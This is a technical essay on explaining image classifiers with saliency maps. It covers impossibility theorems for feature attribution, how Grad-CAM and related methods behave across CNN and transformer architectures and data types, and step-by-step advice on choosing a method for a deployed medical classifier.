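If each criterion ranked eleven methods independently at random, about 8.8 of them would be undominated on average with five criteria, and 7.3 with four. In the actual ResNet-50 results, seven methods were undominated on all five criteria, which isn't far from random, but only three were undominated when sparseness was excluded. The other four criteria therefore seem to agree with each other more than they would by chance, though one table of eleven related methods is weak evidence for that.

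This arithmetic does not explain why criteria would conflict. Researchers have proved that some conflicts are unavoidable for certain kinds of methods.

### A good fit in one place can be a bad fit elsewhere

One way to think of a saliency map is as a simple stand-in for the network. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all fit a linear function $g$ to the network $f$. Each method does this over its own collection of altered inputs around $x$, which they call a neighbourhood:

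$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\ \ell(f,g,x,\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration drawn from the distribution $Z$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the network $f$ and the stand-in $g$. The weights of $g^*$ are the saliency map. For SmoothGrad, $\xi$ is random noise and the mismatch is $\|\nabla f(x+\xi)-w\|^2$, where $w$ holds the weights of $g$. The average of this squared distance is smallest when $w$ is the mean of the gradients, and the mean gradient over noisy copies of the input is the SmoothGrad map.

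| Method | Altered inputs | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Almost no noise added | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with noise in place of hiding) | Noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Whole input dimmed very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Whole input dimmed by any amount | Slopes |
| LIME | Random parts hidden, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Outputs |
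| Kernel SHAP | Random parts hidden, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One part hidden at a time | Drops in output |

Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from this. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. Any linear function $g^*$ has a worst-case error of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood of $x$, however well it fits its own. The error is at least $d$ at the input where $g^*$ is furthest from the network, because no linear function has a worst-case error below $d$. The line segment from $x$ to that input is therefore a neighbourhood where $g^*$ has an error of at least $d$.

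Take $f(x)=x^2$ at the input $x=1$. The gradient corresponds to the tangent, $2x-1$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 corresponds to the straight line from baseline to input, $x$. At $x=0.9$, where the true output is 0.81, the tangent is closer, giving 0.80 while the Integrated Gradients line gives 0.90. At $x=0$, where the true output is 0, the Integrated Gradients line is exact and the tangent gives −1. Between 0 and 1, the best possible line has a maximum error of 0.125, compared with 1 for the tangent and 0.25 for the Integrated Gradients line.

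The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If the network is linear, $d$ is 0 and one explanation can fit everywhere. If the network is strongly curved, the neighbourhood where an explanation fits poorly might consist of images that an X-ray machine would never produce. And once a user has chosen a neighbourhood, the theorem doesn't rule out a best method for it.

The framework also leaves out Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, DeepLIFT, LRP and Guided Backprop. Han and colleagues put Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps don't depend on the model. This seems inconsistent with the weight-randomization test, in which Grad-CAM's maps changed.

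Their experiment on faithfulness tests is more useful in practice. They trained a small neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features, explained 100 predictions, and altered the features that each method had scored lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should leave the prediction almost unchanged. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern with credit data. So the person who designs the test can unintentionally determine which group of methods does best.

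In LATEC, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked below the plain gradient for faithfulness, even though they work by hiding pixels, as do most of the faithfulness metrics in the image benchmarks. The reason may only be that the two methods had so few masked images to fit.

Han and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a method, which is that it should return the model's weights when the model is itself linear. If $f(x)=2x$ and $x=3$, the gradient returns the weight, 2, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 returns 6. They therefore recommend the gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous inputs, or versions of the other methods that don't multiply by the input. But 6 is how much the feature added to the score, so a user who wants to know that has no reason to follow the rule.

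### Complete attributions and local behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make Integrated Gradients and Shapley values useless for a very common kind of question, which is how the output would change if a feature changed a little. Both methods satisfy completeness, and many people take this as a reason to trust them.

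Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the feature scores add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, or minus the average baseline output if there are several baselines. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The problem arises even with a single feature. Let the input be $x=1$ and the baseline 0. Completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever the function does between those points. The functions below interpolate linearly between the values shown.

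| Function | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution | Slope at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | −4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A and B both get an attribution of 1, but near $x=1$ a small increase in the feature raises A and lowers B. This difference shows up in the gradient, which is the slope, but not in the attribution. C has five times the attribution of A, although the two functions are identical for $x \ge 0.5$.

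The general proof uses the same trick. Suppose a user has a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour within a distance $\delta$ of the input, and answers it with any rule $h$ that turns attributions into a probability of saying yes. Let two models have the same attributions $\phi$, although the right answer is no for one and yes for the other. The rule says yes to both with probability $h(\phi)$. Its guaranteed chance of a correct no (the specificity) is therefore at most $1-h(\phi)$, and its guaranteed chance of a correct yes (the sensitivity) is at most $h(\phi)$, so

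$$\text{Spec}+\text{Sens}\le 1$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so it does just as well.

Such a pair of models must exist. Bilodeau and colleagues construct it by fixing the behaviour they want near $x$ and changing the function farther away until the attribution takes whatever value they choose. With several features, linearity lets them change one feature's function at a time. The construction requires a baseline at least partly outside the region of interest, as a black image usually is, and a class of models flexible enough to contain the changed functions. Moderately sized ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and these methods give correct answers for linear models.

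This result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect. The explanation can fail in the region the user asked about, even if that region is tiny, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem implies only that it fails somewhere, possibly far from anything the user cares about. The result covers Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and the usual form of SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the form of SHAP that accounts for the visible features, but they haven't proved it.

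This is still a worst-case result. One pair of models is enough to break the guarantee, and the proof doesn't show how often training produces models like B. The result also doesn't affect the other use of these scores. If the radiologist wants to know how the score divides up relative to the baseline, as in the earlier example $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, completeness is the property she needs.

People do use the scores for what-if questions, though. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs a feature that varies over a range and a trial either uses a criterion or doesn't. But the inference can still fail. Suppose some outcome is 1 when a trial uses exactly one of two criteria and 0 otherwise. Adding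 the first criterion raises the outcome by 1 if it goes in first and lowers it by 1 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Yet dropping it from a trial that uses both changes the outcome from 0 to 1.

#### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

Real models may behave better than the worst case in a theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments and a calculation for very simple models. One example is $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The slope is $2a-1$, which is positive when $a>0.5$. If the baseline values have mean 0 and a mean square $m$ between 0.5 and 1, the attribution is $a(1-m)-1$, which is positive only when $a>1/(1-m)$, a number above 2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for every $a$ between 0.5 and 2, which covers 29% of the models.

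The published result depends on the baseline having mean 0, but the statement leaves out this condition. With a mean of 0.8 and a mean square of 0.7, the attribution is $0.3a-0.2$, and its sign is wrong for only about 6% of the models. So even in a model class this small, the failure rate depends a good deal on the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (on wine and credit approval, for example) and three of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase than after a decrease, and whether it varied unusually strongly. Then they checked how well the attributions predicted both results.

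SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but not reliably. On images, all five methods performed about as well as random guessing.

The result for tables is fairly convincing, because it comes from ordinary trained networks and because other methods could answer the same questions. The image result is harder to interpret. For a small enough change, the gradient provably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, so its failure on images needs an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that image models are more complex. But they also treated single pixels as features, and they mention that smaller changes sometimes didn't move the output at the computer's precision. Some of the "correct" answers for single pixels may therefore have been rounding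 error. Their SHAP scores for images also came from hiding groups of pixels, while the questions were about individual ones. We can't learn much from these pixel tests about a heatmap that marks a whole region of the lung.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe a related proof that does involve robustness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven showed that methods whose scores change continuously with the input can fail to show people which way to move a feature. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose value on some feature is below −1 or above 1. An applicant just above 0 should raise the value, and one just below 0 should lower it. A continuous score can't switch abruptly between these directions, so close to 0 it has to be uninformative or wrong. For at least some applicants, then, a robust map can't show the correct direction. These proofs don't cover complexity or localization, so the benchmarks'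 conflicts over those criteria may come from the data or the metrics.

### Correlated features and retraining

Hospitals retrain their models, and the owner might hope that the list of important features stays the same. In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, three independent researchers, prove that this hope can conflict with faithfulness when features are correlated. They consider a ranking of features by overall importance and define three properties:

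- The ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which is about sums.

Suppose a model predicts heart disease from a table that includes two blood measurements, P and Q, which nearly always rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on P, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on Q and predicts equally well. Caraker and colleagues call the existence of two such models the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to put one measurement first, say P. If the ranking is also stable, it puts P first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

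The trade-offs therefore depend almost entirely on whether the Rashomon property holds for the features. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold if the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, because training is then just as likely to produce the model with the two features swapped. They concede that one step of this argument is informal. Real measurements are also rarely interchangeable. In their simulations at a correlation of 0.7, the ranking of the features differed between two retrained models 53% of the time when the features had equal effects, and never when the effects differed by 0.2.

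The preprint's results conflict at a correlation of 0.9. For an effect difference of 0.2, one table shows 48% disagreement, while a finer series of runs shows none. The general pattern is plausible, but it would be unwise to rely on these figures for the exact boundary.

Lean 4, a proof-checking program, has verified 305 theorems and lemmas in the preprint from 16 axioms. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but it can't establish that the axioms describe real models. The core theorem needs only the Rashomon property, so few of its assumptions could be false. The numerical predictions depend on further axioms about how boosted decision trees divide their splits between correlated features. For a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula $1/(1-\rho^2)$ predicts that the favoured feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In Caraker and colleagues' own runs,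 it got 1.3 to 2.5 times as many, depending on tree depth. They add a correction factor and call the results order-of-magnitude predictions.

Lean doesn't check the preprint's prose either. The preprint describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is wrong because SHAP satisfies both.

#### What this means for a heatmap

The theorem concerns global rankings, in which each feature has one importance score for the whole model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. A heatmap scores the pixels of one image, and a given pixel shows different anatomy in different patients. Caraker and colleagues briefly argue that scores for single inputs are at least as unstable on average. They assume that averaging over patients reduces noise in the scores without changing the gap between two features. But the gap can be much larger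 for one patient than on average, for instance if P matters most for half the patients and Q for the other half.

Something similar probably happens with neighbouring pixels, which are usually highly correlated. The heatmap could easily highlight different ones after the model is retrained. A radiologist would hardly notice, since the pixels are in the same spot. It would matter more if two distant signs of a disease usually occurred together and the heatmap switched from one to the other after retraining.

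#### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training $M$ models with different random seeds and averaging their importance scores. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, rankings from single models disagreed on 18.7% of pairs within the correlated groups, compared with 3.7% for rankings from averages over 25 models. The results at correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 were similar. Caraker and colleagues claim in the preprint's summary that 25 models bring disagreement below 1%, which these figures don't support.

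The number of models needed depends on how large the real difference between two features is. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between their scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next, a 5% chance of getting the order wrong requires about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

When the noise is twice the gap, this comes to 11 models. For the least stable pair in a well-known breast cancer dataset, it comes to about 120 models. With 25 models, the order of that pair still flipped 29.8% of the time.

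If two features are interchangeable, averaging alone never settles their order, because the tiny difference that remains is equally likely to favour either one. The user has to declare a tie when the gap is too small to trust, which leaves the ranking incomplete. A competing approach in the same experiment explicitly leaves two features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. At a correlation of 0.9, it had a disagreement rate of 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

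Averaging also changes what the scores describe. Averaged scores suit a researcher who wants to know which measurements tend to matter for predicting a disease. But the owner of a deployed classifier relies on one particular model, and the average over 25 others may be unfaithful to it. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend using that model's own scores, with a warning that these are unstable.

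### Asking the model directly

These impossibility results concern someone who has only a summary of the model, such as a map or a ranking. A user who can run the model doesn't have to rely on the summary. In the one-feature example, one more run at $x=0.9$ distinguishes A from B, because A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 1.2.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to $\delta$ can shift the output by at least $\varepsilon$ or has no effect at all. The user tries $n$ random values and says yes if any of them changes the output. This never gives a false yes, and it catches a real effect with probability at least

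$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. The number of tries needed rises steeply if several features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per try drops to roughly $0.4^{10}$, about 1 in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

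That figure is also a worst case, for a model that reacts only to one specific combination of pixel values. A narrower question can take far less computation to answer. The owner can check whether the chest classifier would still flag the image with the watermark painted over by running it once on the altered image, although the result depends on what replaces the watermark.

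## How results change with the model and the data

Running a model on an altered image works the same way for every kind of network, but most saliency methods also use internal quantities such as gradients, feature maps or attention weights. These methods were designed for particular networks. On a different architecture, the same formula usually still produces a heatmap, but it may not mean much.

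The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers one CNN and seven transformers that mix information across the image in different ways. The table gives each model's localization scores for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. For comparison, a random point scores 0.61 in the pointing game, and a random map scores 0.18 in the energy version.

| Model | How it mixes information | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM++, pointing game | Grad-CAM, energy version |
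|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (the standard ViT) | Attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | Attention inside small windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken copy of the features | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention inside blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutions and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
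| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

### Grad-CAM and flat features

Grad-CAM assumes that each cell of the last feature grid describes the matching spot in the image, and that the class score depends on that grid. The standard ViT breaks the second assumption because it predicts from the class token alone. The final patch tokens don't affect the score, so their gradient is zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore took the features from the start of the last block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token, and Grad-CAM then worked well.

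Grad-CAM failed on the two EfficientViT models. These use linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than the square of that number. On EfficientViT-B2, the peak of the Grad-CAM map landed in the object's box less often than a random point would.

Nishankar and colleagues checked that EfficientViT has the same 7 by 7 feature grid as Swin-B and PVT-v2, so a missing grid is not the explanation. They also measured how much the strength of the features varied across the grid in 20 images. The standard deviation was 0.29 of the mean on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin-B, so EfficientViT's features are flatter, at least in this small sample.

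Their explanation is that linear attention gives every cell access to the whole image, which flattens the features and leaves Grad-CAM with a sharp peak in the wrong place. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Every patch in the standard ViT also has access to the whole image, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there, so that access can't be enough to cause the failure. The rest of the explanation could easily be checked by measuring flatness on all eight models.

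### Gradients and hidden patches

A plain gradient can be computed for any differentiable model, but its pointing-game score falls from 0.82 on ResNet-50 to between 0.58 and 0.65 on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, about the same as for a random point. Integrated Gradients falls from 0.92 to between 0.62 and 0.66 on the same four models. Both methods score 0.90 on MobileViT-v2.

Attention windows can't explain the drop in general, since ViT-B/16 has no windows and shows the same drop. They may well affect the maps, though. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that windows restrict the routes gradients can take between patches.

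Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs, yet its score also drops, from 0.95 on ResNet-50 to 0.66 on MaxViT-S. Part of the decline may therefore come from differences between the models. If MaxViT-S relies more on the background than ResNet-50 does, a faithful map should highlight the background more often. MaxViT-S may also react differently to a covered patch. LIME has the highest minimum score of any method in the pointing game, never falling below 0.80, but its maps are among the least robust.

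### Methods built for attention

Attention rollout needs a class token and a full table of attention weights between patches. Of the seven transformers, only ViT-B/16 has both. AttnLRP needs a rule for every operation in the network, and its published rules cover only the standard form of attention.

Rollout produces nothing on the other six models because they have no matrix for it to read. AttnLRP's software can still produce a map by falling back on general rules that contain nothing specific to attention, and a user could easily mistake the result for a proper AttnLRP map. Nishankar and colleagues left those cells blank for this reason. The version of LRP in Captum, a widely used software library, rejects unsupported parts of the network and produces no map, which is less convenient but safer.

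Klein and colleagues ran LRP on transformers in LATEC, but had to use a different propagation rule from the one they used on CNNs. They note that on transformers the total relevance no longer stays the same from layer to layer, and they recommend a method that combines relevance with attention instead.

### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM++ has a mean max-sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16, about 90 times as high. A few extreme images inflate the ViT-B/16 mean, but in the rerun on 100 images the median was still about ten times as high on ViT-B/16 (2.03) as on ResNet-50 (0.19). Plain Grad-CAM's median in the rerun was nearly the same on both models, at 0.26 on ResNet-50 and 0.24 on ViT-B/16.

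In the rerun, Grad-CAM++ also produced constant maps, which contained no information, for 78 of the 100 images on MaxViT-S, 12 on ViT-B/16, and 16 and 10 on the two EfficientViT models. It produced none on the other four models.

The two methods differ in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid. Grad-CAM++ gives each cell its own weight,

$$\alpha = \frac{Y''}{2Y''+S\,Y'''}$$

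where $Y''$ and $Y'''$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to that cell, and $S$ is the sum of the whole feature map. If $Y''=1$ and $SY'''=-1.9$, the denominator is 0.1 and the weight is 10. If $SY'''$ moves to $-1.99$, the weight jumps to 100. A barely visible change to the image could do that.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention brings the denominator close to zero because the sum then combines many terms of different signs, while windowed attention keeps the sum short. This fits their results, in which Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ have nearly equal max-sensitivity on Swin-B (0.204 and 0.206) and PVT-v2 (0.182 and 0.174). But they didn't measure the denominator, and the sum in the formula runs over every cell of the feature map whatever kind of attention the model uses, so windowed attention wouldn't shorten it.

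They also say that the higher derivatives are stable and positive when the score is a weighted sum of the features, as in ResNet-50. For a weighted sum, those derivatives are exactly zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. Implementations commonly avoid this by using the square and cube of the gradient $g$ in their place, which simplifies the weight to

$$\alpha = \frac{g^2}{2g^2+S\,g^3} = \frac{1}{2+S\,g}$$

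Grad-CAM++ counts only positive gradients. In a CNN whose features come out of a ReLU, $S$ can't be negative, so the denominator is at least 2. Transformer features can be negative, and then $Sg$ can reach −2, which makes the denominator zero. Klein and colleagues put ReLUs into their CNNs before training because CAM methods assume non-negative features. So negative features are another possible cause. They can't be the only cause either, because Swin-B's features can be negative too.

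VarGrad has an even larger jump, from 0.86 on PVT-v2 to 73.5 on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that added noise makes patches near the edge of a Swin window cross into the next one, but this can't be right as stated, because noise changes pixel values and a patch's window depends only on its position. VarGrad also reaches 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows. The rerun didn't include VarGrad, so there is no median for judging how much of the 73.5 comes from a few images.

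### Do rankings carry over between architectures?

Klein and colleagues report that rankings in LATEC usually carry over from one architecture to another, with exceptions for CAM methods and LRP. Nishankar and colleagues say that rankings don't transfer reliably. They ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each of their eight models, and the rank correlation across all pairs of models averaged 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

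Some of the conflict comes from what the two benchmarks cover. LATEC doesn't measure localization, and its only transformer for images is a standard ViT, so it couldn't have found the failure on linear attention. But this isn't a full explanation, because weak transfer also shows up on a metric that both benchmarks use. The average correlation for the other metrics follows from the Friedman statistic $\chi^2$ that Nishankar and colleagues report for $k=11$ methods on $N=8$ models:

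$$\bar r = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1)-1}{N-1}$$

For the pointing game, this gives $(34.6/10-1)/7=0.35$, which matches their figure. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation on their published scores, excluding Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

| Metric | Average rank correlation, all eleven methods | Without the two CAM methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.38 | 0.67 |
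| Pointing game | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Max-sensitivity transfers about as weakly as localization does. Both improve a lot without the CAM methods, which are the exception Klein and colleagues named.

LATEC's tables also show method rankings changing with the model. For robustness on images, the CNN and transformer rankings of the 14 methods tested on both have a correlation of only about 0.35. Grad-CAM ties for first place on the CNNs but is around twelfth of 17 on the transformer, and LRP drops from the same tie to fourteenth. Without LRP and the three CAM methods, the correlation rises to 0.90. For faithfulness, it is 0.72 with all 14 methods and 0.84 without those four. Klein and colleagues describe the differences between the CNN and transformer tables as minor, which is fair only if those four methods are left out.

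The two benchmarks' results agree more closely than their summaries do. A CAM method's rank on one architecture is a poor guide to its rank on another, but the rankings of other methods carry over moderately well.

Noise probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. LATEC averages over several metrics, three datasets and two CNNs before it compares rankings, which removes much of the chance variation. Nishankar and colleagues compare single models on single metrics. On MobileViT-v2, the nine non-CAM methods all score between 0.88 and 0.92 in the pointing game, and with 1,000 images their order within that range is partly luck. Faithfulness estimate stays low even without the CAM methods, but that metric barely separates the methods.

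### Images, volumes and point clouds

Klein and colleagues found only small differences between datasets of the same type, such as photographs and retina scans. The type of data (images, volumes or point clouds) mattered much more. The table gives average faithfulness ranks for five methods, where lower is better. Ranks are out of 17 methods for images and volumes, and out of 14 for point clouds.

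| Method | Images | 3D volumes | 3D volumes, eight metrics | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

The column with eight metrics leaves out faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity. On volumes, these three metrics rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, though their rankings on images are far from identical. Real measurements would rarely agree this exactly, so the metrics may have returned equal or missing values and the software may have broken the ties in a fixed order. When these three metrics are left out, LIME and Kernel SHAP look worse on volumes and DeepLIFT looks better.

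LIME has the worst average faithfulness rank of all 17 methods on images but the best of all 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the lower dimension of point clouds, but their settings for LIME could also explain it. On images, LIME scored squares of 16 by 16 pixels, about 196 of them in an image 224 pixels wide. On point clouds, it scored each of the 1,024 points separately, so it had more scores to estimate. They also used lasso regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero, for images and volumes, but ridge regression, which doesn't, for point clouds. The experiment can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the regression. LIME's robustness was poor on all three types of data.

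On CNNs, Grad-CAM ranks third of 14 for faithfulness on images but last on volumes. The three suspicious metrics don't explain the drop, because its average rank on volumes is 12.8 with them and worsens to 14.6 without them. Klein and colleagues observed that its volume maps were blockier and less focused. They suspect this is due to less accurate internal features and the stretching of a coarse grid in three dimensions, and they advise against using CAM methods for volumes. An owner whose classifier processes CT scans as volumes therefore can't rely on Grad-CAM's good results on flat X-rays.

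Expected Gradients also loses its lead on point clouds, where its average rank is 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness. Ranking the 14 methods at random would give each an average of 7.5. Klein and colleagues' recommendation to try Expected Gradients first has good support on images and some on volumes, but not on point clouds.

The way to represent "no information" also depends on the data. Deleting a point from a point cloud would change the size of the input, so Klein and colleagues moved hidden points to the centre of the object. A model may treat the resulting cluster as a feature of the object, much as a classifier can react to a black square on an X-ray.

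A ranking from photographs is weak evidence for a model that takes text, tables or time series as input. LATEC leaves out language because language has its own methods and metrics. A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so noise-based methods such as SmoothGrad have to alter the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Grad-CAM stretches a grid of scores over the image, and that grid has no direct counterpart in a table of patient data. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, LIME was sometimes useful on tables but not on images.

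### Is stability a property of the model?

If a method's robustness depends so much on the architecture, it may not make sense to call a model's explanations stable without naming the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue this in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for the July ICML conference. They want researchers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to require makers of medical AI to name the saliency method they use.

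They use "stability" to mean how much a map changes while a model is being fine-tuned, which is different from both robustness and retraining stability. They took three CNNs pretrained on photographs, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, and adapted them to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the last layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) and nearly the whole network for the next ten. They compared the maps from epochs 8 and 19 for 2,430 test images that all three models classified correctly at both epochs.

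The maps came from Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a related method that weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient. In each map, pixels that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 were marked. The overlap between two maps is the area marked in both divided by the area marked in either.

| Model | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
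| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the highest under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, so only the top two models change places, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

InceptionV3 leads with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 leads with Grad-CAM++, but even this difference depends on how the classes are weighted. The average gives rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, accounts for 53% of it. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3's overlap for tuberculosis is 0.775 and DenseNet201's is 0.617, while an equal average over the other four classes is 0.77 for both models. DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ depends less on the weighting and comes mainly from normal and COVID-19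 images. Pneumonia is the only class for which the order of the two models changes between the methods.

The choice of measure matters more than the choice of method in this table. ResNet50V2 is the most stable model with both methods when judged by the correlation between the early and late maps, but it has the lowest overlap. InceptionV3 with LayerCAM has the highest overlap and the lowest correlation, possibly because its maps are broad. Two unrelated masks that each cover a share $p$ of the image have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$, so masks that cover 87% of the image would score about 0.77 by chance. Elangovan and Ting don't report how much of the image their masks cover.

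High overlap between the maps from the two epochs isn't clearly good, because the models changed between them. InceptionV3 improved the most, with its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) rising from 0.767 to 0.965, yet its LayerCAM maps had the highest overlap. A faithful map might well have changed more. The advice to prefer DenseNet201 when explanations are critical therefore goes further than the evidence. The evidence also comes from only one network of each design and two closely related methods. The significance tests compare images, so they can't show that another DenseNet201 would behave the same way.

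One clear counterexample is enough to show that a stability score for one saliency method doesn't apply to all of them. The August 2026 benchmark provides one, measuring how robust the maps are to small changes in the image while the model stays the same. With Grad-CAM++, the maps are far more robust for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/16, even when comparing medians. With RISE, they are more robust for ViT-B/16, which scores 0.186 against 0.327 for ResNet-50 (lower is better).

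## Selecting a method for a given task and model

Results depend so much on the model and the metric that an owner can't just choose a saliency method from a published ranking. The steps below use published results to shorten the list of candidates, then test the remaining methods on the owner's model.

1. Write down the decision that the map should inform. "Making the classifier transparent" isn't a decision. "The radiologist decides whether to overrule the flag" is one, and it also settles who reads the map and how much time they have.
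2. Turn the decision into a question about the model that has a right answer. "Would the model still flag this X-ray without the shadow?" and "What raised the score above that of an average X-ray?" call for different methods and different baselines. If a few runs of the model on altered images answer the question, the owner can stop here.
3. Choose the criteria that bear on the question, and set a minimum value for each before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to lower the minimum to save a favourite. The score of a random map or an edge detector is a good starting point, because a method that can't beat it adds nothing.
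4. Exclude the methods that need more access to the model than the owner has, don't fit the architecture or take too long. A method that runs without an error message may still not fit, as AttnLRP's fallback rules show.
5. Run known-answer tests on the remaining methods. Randomizing the weights of a copy of the deployed model takes minutes. Planting a shortcut takes longer because it means training another network of the same design, and the result then applies to the design rather than to the deployed weights.
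6. Compare the survivors on the owner's own images, using at least two metrics per criterion that work in different ways, and drop any method that another one dominates. If the metrics for a criterion disagree about the order, treat that criterion as undecided.
7. Record the settings, including the software version, the layer, the baseline, the number of samples, the random seed, and what happens to negative scores. Any of these can change a result as much as a change of method would.
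8. Repeat the tests after each model update. If the new model has the same design, steps 5 and 6 are enough. A new architecture means going back to step 4, and a new use means starting again.

Expert approval of the maps isn't among the criteria in step 3, since a map can look right to an expert without being faithful.

A method's settings need to be chosen as carefully as the method itself. Klein and colleagues tuned theirs for each dataset by looking at the maps, which is common practice. Tuning this way tends to favor settings that make the maps look plausible, so tuning on a known-answer test is safer. Klein and colleagues did check that other reasonable settings left the results of their five top-ranked methods largely unchanged.

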